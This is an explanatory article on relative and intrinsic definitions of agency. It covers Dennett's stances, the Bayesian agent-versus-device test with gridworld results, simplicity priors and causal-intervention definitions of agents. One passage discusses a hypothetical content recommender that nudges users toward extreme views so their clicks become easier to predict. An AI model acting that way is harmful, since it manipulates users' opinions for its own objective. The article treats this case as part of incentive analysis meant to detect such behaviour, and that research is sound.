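# Relative and intrinsic definitions of agency, and the limits of inferring goals from behaviour

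## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

An agent, in the sense common to philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. People attribute goals to one another and, less confidently, to animals, companies and computer programs, nearly always on the basis of behaviour. Researchers disagree about what such an attribution means. Some treat it as an observer's description, to be judged by how well it explains the behaviour, while others treat it as a claim about the system itself that is true or false regardless of the observer. They also disagree about how much behaviour can reveal about a system's goal.

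The usual small example is the thermostat. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. That rule covers everything the thermostat does without mentioning a goal. McCarthy also described the same thermostat as having three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs the beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he kept them partly as a provocation. His other reason was that thermostats measure temperature by many different mechanisms, and the description in terms of beliefs and a goal varies less from one thermostat to another than the mechanism does.

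*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a thermostat. One is an instruction to start heating below a certain temperature, and the other is an instruction to keep the temperature close to that level. The two are about equally simple, which makes the thermostat a borderline case and a useful example of what is in dispute.

### Three questions

People often treat three questions about a thermostat as one: whether it is an agent, what its goal is if it is one, and what it will do in conditions where nobody has observed it. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than it seems to.

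Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a goal from observed behaviour, but they assume that there is a goal to find. As Orseau and colleagues point out, this does not tell an observer whether to count the system as an agent. Given the path of a falling stone, such a method would still search for the goal that best fits it.

An observer can also be sure that something is an agent but unsure what its goal is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. All three goals lead it down the same corridors, and its behaviour can distinguish them only if somebody changes the maze, for example by swapping the cheese for other food.

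To predict behaviour in new conditions from a goal, an observer also needs some account of what the system believes and how competently it acts. Suppose someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, so that the sensor reads 26 °C while the room is at 15 °C. An observer who knows that the switch follows the sensor can correctly predict, without considering any goal, that the heat will stay off. An observer who knows only that the goal is a comfortable room will wrongly expect the heat to come on. The second observer can correct this prediction by also attributing to the thermostat a false belief that the room is too hot. McCarthy allowed for this, saying he would ascribe beliefs about the temperature where errors in the thermometer matter.

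### Dennett's three stances

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he examined systems whose behaviour people can explain by ascribing beliefs to them. He later described three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do, in *True Believers* (1981).

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The strategy should always work in principle, but it is seldom practical for anything complicated.

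In the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing has a certain design and will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction is good only while the clock works as it should. Dennett says the observer must return to the physical stance to predict what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do.

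To take the intentional stance is to treat a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Under Dennett's rules, the observer assumes that the system believes the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort. The observer also assumes perfect rationality at first, then revises that assumption downwards as the case requires. This often leaves a short list of likely actions. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, and an observer taking the intentional stance can pick these out without knowing anything about the player's brain.

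One worry is that the strategy works on too many things. Dennett applies it to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician once described to him as looking for the best way to ground. He then considers the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to remain there, the strategy correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that attributing these beliefs and desires to the lectern gains nothing, because everyone already knew that it would stay put and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit.

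That answer seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is, since an engineer can do without the intentional stance for a thermostat, while a layman may find the stance useful. Dennett rejects this conclusion, arguing that adopting the stance is a free choice but how well it would work is an objective fact. He later defended this position under the name "real patterns".

### Relative and intrinsic definitions

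On a relative definition, a system is an agent only with respect to an observer, a set of hypotheses or a choice of description. Orseau and colleagues give one such definition, in which a mechanical observer calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a "device", a system described directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give another in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, where they argue that any judgement of agency presupposes a reference frame, a set of choices about things like where the system ends and what counts as a goal. For example, a thermostat's output is heat if the boiler is counted as part of the system, but an electrical signal if the boiler is counted as part of its environment.

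An intrinsic definition makes agency depend on facts about the system, regardless of who describes it. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require, among other things, that an agent distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer drawing the boundary. A table, a lamp, a pen and some paper make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. On this view, a living organism sets itself apart through its own activity, whereas a thermostat does not.

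McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, seek a theory of what they call "as-if" agency, the sense in which even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. They leave open whether a "true" agent must meet some further condition. Orseau and colleagues make the agent description and the device description compete for probability, whereas McGregor and colleagues regard a mechanism and a goal as two kinds of explanation that can both hold for the same behaviour.

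### Behavioural and internal evidence

The distinction between relative and intrinsic definitions is easily confused with the distinction between studying a system's behaviour and studying its mechanism.

There is a case for examining a system's internal mechanism. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour becomes the mark of agency by default, and that researchers risk confusing mimicry with agency. But an observer with full access to the mechanism may still have choices to make.

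The clearest example comes from Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Their observer knows every internal state of the system, the action that goes with each state, and how each sensor reading changes the state. None of this tells the observer what the system is for. The observer has to specify a "good set", such as all the conditions in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. Next the observer assigns a belief to each internal state, in the form of a set of conditions that the environment might be in. This assignment is not arbitrary. Write ψ(x) for the belief assigned to state x, r(x) for the action the system takes in that state, and u(x, s) for the state it moves to after sensor reading s. The assignment must then satisfy

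update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

where "update" gives the conditions that remain possible for someone who started with the old belief, took the action and saw the reading. In words, the new belief may forget things, but it may not rule out anything that the evidence leaves open.

Virgo and colleagues proved that any system able to stay within its good set, given a suitable starting point, has an interpretation of this kind, in which it always believes that its goal is satisfied. Even a doorstop has one, with a single belief that never changes, though they call it trivial. They regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real features of the system. But the observer still chooses where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it, and different observers may choose differently.

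Earlier work had reached a similar result for probabilistic beliefs. According to *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), a system may have several consistent interpretations, and its dynamics alone do not determine which is "correct". Biehl and Virgo (2022) made interpretation part of the definition of an agent in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, where an agent is a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a decision problem in which part of the world is hidden.

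Dennett makes much the same point less formally. If a thermostat's control mechanism is disconnected from the boiler and attached to different inputs and outputs, it will regulate the water in a tank, though nothing inside the mechanism has changed. He adds that repurposing a system this way gets harder as the system becomes more complex. A heating controller that can see people shivering, look up the season and shop around for fuel would fit very few other jobs.

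The opposite mismatch also occurs. A biologist may accept an intrinsic definition of agency, which concerns how a cell is organised, but have only the cell's behaviour as evidence, such as its path as it swims towards sugar.

### Terms and formulas

A **policy** is the rule giving the probability of each action after each history of inputs, including histories that never occur. The history matters because the current input may not determine the action. For example, when McCarthy's thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 20 °C, the heat is on if the room has been warming up from 19 °C and off if it has been cooling down from 21 °C. McGregor and colleagues assume a theorist who knows the whole policy, but someone who has watched a thermostat through one winter has seen only one sequence of inputs and actions.

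A **reward function** represents a goal by giving a number to each state or outcome. For the thermostat, it might be 1 when the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C, and 0 otherwise. Some authors call it a utility function.

The standard model of an environment is a **Markov decision process**. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and for every state s and action a the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, then room temperature alone is not enough of a state, and the modeller has to include the temperature of the radiators. The value Q(s, a) of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it and choosing the best actions from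 then on:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′)]

**Inverse reinforcement learning** looks for a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. If a mouse turns towards the cheese at every junction, for example, inverse reinforcement learning might assign a high reward to the cheese's square. McGregor and colleagues note that the observer usually knows the environment already and has to infer only the goal.

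Real systems make mistakes, so the observer also needs a rule linking values to choices. An **epsilon-greedy** agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and something else with probability ε. In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, the best actions share 1 − ε equally and all the others share ε equally. A **Boltzmann-rational** agent takes better actions with exponentially higher probability:

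P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (sum over all actions b of exp(β Q(s, b)))

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more often. If three actions have values 3, 2 and 0, the Boltzmann probabilities at β = 1 are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.3 gives 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The two agents take the best action about equally often, but the Boltzmann agent's mistakes are mostly small, while the epsilon-greedy agent makes large mistakes as often as small ones.

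An observer's **prior** is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the **posterior** is the probability they give it afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Suppose an observer thinks a mouse is equally likely to be seeking cheese or wandering. A seeker turns towards the cheese nine times in ten, and a wanderer does so half the time. The probability of three turns in a row towards the cheese is 0.729 for a seeker and 0.125 for a wanderer, so after seeing them the observer's posterior for seeking is about 0.85.

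Simplicity is one common source of priors. The **description length** of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. A hypothesis of length ℓ gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. **Kolmogorov complexity**, the limiting case, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string on a fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Changing the computer also changes its value, by at most an amount that doesn't depend on the string. That hardly matters for very long strings, but it could easily determine which of two ten-word descriptions of a thermostat counts as simpler.

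A **causal model** is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and an **intervention** sets one of the variables from outside rather than observing its value. The arrows matter because, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, probabilities alone do not show that diseases cause symptoms rather than the reverse. In a house, high thermostat readings go with a warm room. Someone who closes a warm hand around the sensor intervenes on the reading. The reading goes up without the room getting warmer, and the room then begins to cool because the boiler has switched off.

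## Agency as the better of two explanations

Orseau and colleagues define agency by comparing the probabilities of two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent with a goal, or that it is a device. The observer supplies the lists of possible goals and devices, so two observers can watch the same behaviour and reach different probabilities.

Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone. Describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground would still require an explanation of why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. A goal is the better explanation for the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well by reacting to the board position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

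### The definition, step by step

At each time step the system receives an input x and gives an output y. The observer takes the inputs as given and asks how probable the outputs are under each kind of explanation.

A device d is any rule that gives the probability of each next output, given the inputs and outputs so far. The observer assigns every device on the list a weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. If the system is some device or other, the probability of the whole sequence of outputs is the weighted average

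M_d(y | x) = sum over devices d of w_d × d(y | x)

The observer then does the same with goals. For each reward function u on the list, the observer uses a model of the environment to find the best actions at every step, and from these works out π_u(y | x), the probability that an imperfect agent pursuing u would have acted as the system did. The average over goals is

M_g(y | x) = sum over reward functions u of w_u × π_u(y | x)

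Before watching, the observer considers agent and device equally likely. The two priors of 1/2 cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Because these are averages and not best fits, a longer list of devices isn't automatically an advantage. Adding devices makes it more likely that one of them fits, but leaves less weight for each.

The imperfect agents are epsilon-greedy, and the observer doesn't know their error rate ε. Choosing the best-fitting ε afterwards would give the agent explanation an unfair advantage. Orseau and colleagues instead average over every value from 0 to 1, treating all of them as equally likely. If the system took a best action on k of T steps, the average is

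∫ (1 − ε)^k × ε^(T − k) dε = 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. To get π_u, the observer multiplies this by 1/n for each step on which the system took one of n equally good best actions, and by 1/(A − n) for each step on which it took one of the others, where A is the number of actions available.

Suppose there are four actions and only one is best at each step. Twenty best actions in a row then have a probability of 1/21. A single mistake anywhere lowers this to 1/1260. That is still far above the probability of producing the same sequence by choosing at random, which is about one in a trillion.

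### Balloons in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues built a small simulated maze to try out the definition. In it, a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons. The experimenter can steer the triangle along any path, so they were testing what the observer concludes from it.

The observer considers only four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else, and it chooses its moves knowing where it is in the maze. But the devices detect only what is in the next cell in the direction of their last move (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons), and they store only that move. This gives 24 possible contexts and about 3 × 10^14 rules that assign one move to each context.

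Devices can also be unreliable. In each context a device has some probability of making each of the four moves, and the observer averages over all such probabilities. If a context came up n times, and the system made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, that context contributes a factor of

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and M_d is the product of these factors.

For example, a triangle that runs in a tight circle, turning at every step, meets four contexts: an empty cell ahead after each of the four moves. It always makes the same move in each context. In 25 steps it meets three of the contexts six times and the other seven times. The factors are 1/84, 1/84, 1/84 and 1/120, so M_d is about 1 in 71 million. Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithms of these numbers, which the table below lists as costs. The value for a device here is 18.1. A lower value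 means a better explanation, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.1 | 37.5 | about 270 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slowly to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
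| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the unrounded costs are 18.16 and 11.31. The difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or roughly 0.999. This assumes equal priors. An observer who initially thought that only one in a thousand such triangles was an agent would end up close to undecided.

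The slow path takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, yet it supports the agent explanation more strongly than the direct path does. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. A longer path also lets more evidence build up.

Neither explanation predicts the random moves well. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would produce a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either explanation. The observer still assigns a probability of 0.92 to the system being a device, because the calculation allows only these two explanations.

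When the triangle followed the walls, the calculation classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think a simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front, removes the appearance of agency. They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation showed only that reacting to walls explains the path better than chasing a balloon does.

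### A change of goal halfway

People often change their minds partway through a task. To allow for this, Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle towards one balloon and then, before it got there, redirected it to the green one.

Treating the triangle as a device gives this path a score of 64.5, where lower is better. Treating it as an agent with one fixed goal gives a score of 92.1, because much of the path leads away from whichever balloon the observer picks as the goal. The odds are about 10^12 to 1 in favour of the device explanation.

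Orseau and colleagues then let the agents switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The cost as an agent fell to 30.3, and the odds became about 7 × 10^14 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path, the devices and the four balloons were unchanged.

Each change of goal adds roughly ln(t + 1) + ln 4 to the penalty, which is about 4.4 at step 20. Without this addition, the result would prove little, because an agent that could change goals at every step would fit almost any path. One switch is easily justified on this path, where it saves about 62, but a triangle that changed course every few steps would soon lose the advantage. For a system that never switches, allowing switches adds at most ln(t + 1) to the penalty.

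The second verdict therefore seems better, but nothing in the first calculation showed the mistake. Odds of a trillion to one compare only the goals and devices that the observer thought of, and don't measure whether the observer thought of enough of them.

Even the observer who allowed for switching could not always identify the goal. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seemed to be heading for some balloon other than the magenta one, but the observer could not tell which. After the turn, the observer became certain that the green balloon was the goal only once the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

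### When every program counts as a device

To avoid leaving anything out, an observer could include every device that a computer program can express. Orseau and colleagues consider this option but did not use it in the gridworld. Each program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), as in the description-length priors above. If a program of ℓ bits describes the system correctly, M_d is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the program gives to the behaviour. Not knowing the program in advance therefore lowers that probability by a factor of at most 2^ℓ, which is fixed for a given program.

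Unfortunately, the list of programs now includes agents. Take a planner, a program that reads a description of a goal and computes the best actions for it, and suppose that it is c bits long. Followed by a goal of ℓ(u) bits, it makes a program of c + ℓ(u) bits that behaves exactly like an agent with that goal but counts as a device. Orseau and colleagues call such a planner an "interpreter". Adding up over all goals gives

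M_d ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g

and so the odds for agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. The odds on the goal-switching path, for example, would be possible only if the shortest planner took about 50 bits or more.

The limit also depends on the programming language. In a language with planning built in, c could be close to zero, and an observer could then hardly ever judge anything more likely to be an agent than a device. The choice of language matters much less for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that it changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. But a constant difference can decide whether a system is judged to be an agent.

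Vanessa Kosoy's measure of agency has a similar difficulty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares it with the measure by Orseau and colleagues. Roughly, for each goal, Kosoy takes the length of the shortest program that serves the goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal's description. The system's score is the largest difference across all goals. A comment on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* points out that some very agentic programs might score low, because explicit optimisation algorithms are short.

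Orseau and colleagues suggest a **speed prior** for devices, which takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. Doubling the running time lowers the program's weight about as much as adding one bit to its length. A planner that searches through many possible futures is slow, so it gets much less weight than it would if only length counted.

How much this helps depends on how slow planning has to be. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Exorcizing the Speed Prior* gives the example of solving a system of linear equations. Trying every possibility takes exponentially long, but Gaussian elimination is short and fast. Finding the way to a balloon in a small maze is also easy for a computer, so the planner would keep most of its weight in that case.

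The speed prior also creates a problem because it penalises a device for its computing time but doesn't penalise an agent for its planning, since only the goal needs describing. McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, so an observer can redescribe devices as agents. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. As a possible correction, they suggest giving a goal of ℓ(u) bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)), so that a 10-bit goal counts as if it were 20 bits long.

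They offer this only as an example, and it isn't obvious why the factor should be 2. The correction also penalises long goals rather than difficult planning. Winning at Go takes an enormous amount of planning, but the correction would hardly affect it because the goal is short.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to avoid counting everything as an agent. It lets the observer restrict goals to variables other than the system's own actions, such as its position in a maze. This rules out the trivial goal of doing whatever the system does, but the observer has to choose the variables.

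### Small choices and lucky accidents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the definition as a compression test, in which a system is an agent if a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. They object that this test cannot work when the system has very few possible actions. A single choice between left and right already has a very short description, which a goal cannot shorten.

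If a mouse turns towards the cheese once, the formulas give that turn a probability of 1/2 under both explanations, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

The best reply is probably that an observer should be undecided after one turn and that more turns would help. Suppose the cheese is on the left in ten trials and on the right in ten others, and the mouse goes to it every time. With two actions, the device formula gives a probability of 1/11 for each position of the cheese, or 1/121 in total. For an agent whose only possible goal is the cheese, the probability is 1/21. The odds are then about 6 to 1 in favour of an agent, rising to about 26 to 1 after 100 trials split evenly between left and right. The odds rise slowly even though the mouse never makes a mistake, so the objection keeps some force in small problems.

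MacDermott and colleagues show explicitly how the amount of evidence depends on the size of the problem. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does, using Boltzmann-rational policies with the best-fitting value of β. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. The maximum rises with more decisions or more options.

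Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they mention that it could be given a negative score instead. The formula of Orseau and colleagues has the same feature when there are only two actions, because it allows for agents with an error rate of 1.

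Kenton and colleagues also object that the test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so it might pass as an agent.

A defender of the definition can reply that the rock must also be poorly described as a device, and it is not, because "stays where it is" is a shorter description than any goal about water. This reply works if the observer gives simple devices more weight, as the description-length prior does, but the gridworld formulas do not. Suppose the triangle moves straight down a narrow corridor for 20 steps, with a balloon at the far end. The device formula gives 1/1771, while the agent formula gives at least 1/84, even after dividing the weight among four balloons. The odds favour an agent by at least 21 to 1, although "keep going" would explain the path perfectly well.

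Accidental success is also less likely when a task is hard. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. They computed the best policy for reaching goal regions of different sizes. The policy scored 37.8 on their measure when the region was one square, 21.4 for two squares, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. They interpret this as showing that success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies would do well. A rock that blocked a pipe by luck would still get a positive score, but a low one if the pipe was easy to block.

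However, comparing a goal with random guessing is a less demanding test than comparing it with a device, because a simple reflex can be far from random. Xu and Rivera also use a random baseline in one version of their measure, which is how much more likely a policy is to appear among the optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions than among randomly chosen policies. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart in small, artificial ten-state environments. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which the optimal policies did less. The same kinds of classifier were not good enough at separating policies that were optimal for rewards in a few places from policies that were optimal for rewards everywhere.

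Another reply to the rock example is that the observer could keep watching until the pipe changes. If the pipe widened and the rock let water through, the goal of blocking the flow would explain the rock's behaviour less well. But an observer who only watches may wait a long time for this. Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their definition would generally exclude a trained network that can no longer learn, even one that plays Go as well as AlphaGo's policy network.

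## Definitions that ask how a system would respond to change

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. The rock in the pipe fails this test. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit probably passes, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

The firm has to learn of the change, since nobody expects it to respond to a shift in demand that it cannot notice. To apply the definition, an observer has to change the world in a way the system can detect, then compare the system's policy before and after.

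### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

Write p for the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, here 0.75, and q for the probability that the cheese is on the right. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

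P(cheese | right) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Going left succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants the cheese should go right.

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, the two percentages swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. The mouse then does best by setting off away from the cheese's likely location, because it will probably slide the other way. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again. A mouse that just liked going right would go right in all four cases.

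The change has to be large enough to alter which action is best. With q at 0.6, going right succeeds 55% of the time, which is still more often than going left, so even a perfect cheese-seeker would keep going right.

### How the procedure finds a decision and a goal

Kenton and colleagues use the term object-level variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a **mechanism variable**, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable is p for the mouse's position, q for whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse's policy for its choice.

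Pushing the mouse into the left square in one round intervenes on an object-level variable, while making the floor more slippery in every round intervenes on a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse plays the same game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. It can adapt to the slippery floor, which is there in every round, but not to a single push that comes after it has chosen. Its policy is what it has settled on once it stops learning.

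The experimenter first looks for causal arrows by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one of the two, and checking whether the other responds. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. If the mouse's policy changes when only q changes, there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. There is also an arrow from the ice mechanism to the policy.

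The mouse presumably cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To confirm this, the experimenter can cut the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wanted only cheese would then stop adapting to the ice. There is no similar link to cut for the cheese, because getting it leads to nothing further in this model.

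Another check is to cut the link between the mouse's choice and its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chose. If its policy still changed with the location of the cheese, what the choice achieves could not explain the change. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if the response remains when the outcome has no further effects but disappears when the choice has no effects. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of something the agent wants for its own sake to the mechanism of a decision. The procedure therefore classifies the mouse's choice as a decision, getting the cheese as its goal, and the mouse's position as neither.

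Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer under some demanding assumptions. For example, agents must always choose the best available policy and break ties in the same way, and the experimenter must be able to impose any rule on any variable. A real mouse would not meet these conditions. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still identifies the real decisions, but it may also identify false ones. It can also wrongly count a person and a robot with the same goal as a single agent.

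MacDermott and colleagues describe the procedure as theoretical rather than something people can apply in practice, but it can still be useful as a thought experiment. Researchers draw diagrams of the decisions and goals in an AI system to work out its incentives, and *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents the procedure as a way to check that such a diagram is accurate.

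One of their cases is a content recommender that might nudge users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from data on past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the predicted clicks, and finally the recommender's policy, a path that the original diagram did not show. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people's opinions, which by their definition is a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

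### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent under their definition.

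Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems the same way. Reinforcement learning would produce a different policy in an environment where actions had different effects, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy alone generally does not count as one. They concede that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

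This definition explains why a thermostat seems to have a purpose, but it is also very broad. A hammer's makers would have made it differently if nails were different, so the hammer and its factory would together qualify as an agent, though few people would call them one. It might be better to say that the designers are the agents and the hammer is something they decided on.

The same question arises for parts of animals. In a comment on the forum post presenting Kenton and colleagues' definition, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution, as a thermostat's comes from its designers. He wanted to distinguish such cases from what he called "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. He counted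 humans as proper agents but thought ants probably weren't quite. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and other members of the same research group, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. An observer could measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it does afterwards, and how wide a range of changes it can cope with. This seems better than a yes-or-no verdict, because a person and a thermostat both respond to changes in heating, but the thermostat responds only as fast as a manufacturer can release a new model.

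### What counts as a mechanism

The procedure begins with a list of variables already divided into mechanisms and object-level variables. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition does not determine this division. They describe a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves. They argue that this is essentially the same causal model as the mouse on ice, except that none of its variables is labelled as a mechanism, so the procedure finds no agent.

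The division also affects whether a frozen policy counts as adapting. Suppose a trained network can no longer learn, but it can see the cheese and always moves towards it. If the cheese is usually on the right and an experimenter starts putting it mostly on the left, the network will start going mostly left. Its rule for turning what it sees into a movement has not changed, so an observer who calls that rule its policy will conclude that it did not adapt. An observer whose model leaves out what the network sees will conclude that it adapted, because they will notice only that it used to go right and now goes left.

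A language model's weights may be fixed, but if a user explains in the prompt that the rules of a game have changed, the model may well play differently. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the observer takes the model's policy to be the fixed rule from prompts to replies or the way it plays after reading the prompt. *Agency from a causal perspective* puts language models at the most flexible of four levels of adaptation that Dennett distinguished, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

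Everitt answered Carey that repetition provides a natural division. Kenton and colleagues show this with an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and updates its policy. In a diagram of two rounds, the policy in round two depends on the option chosen and the reward received in round one, and so indirectly on the rule that generates rewards. The policy and the reward rule are mechanisms because they last from one round to the next. Kenton and colleagues then remove that choice and reward from the diagram and merge the two copies of each mechanism, which leaves a direct arrow from the reward rule to the policy.

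Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, develops this idea further, starting from a step-by-step model of learning and deriving a model of the system after learning has settled. Ånestrand compares this to moving from Dennett's physical stance to his intentional stance. The approach suits a system that repeatedly plays the same game. For a language model, the observer would still have to choose whether to count one reply, one conversation or a whole training run as a round.

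Even with the mechanisms settled, the choice of variables affects what counts as a decision or a goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the procedure classifies the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the goal.

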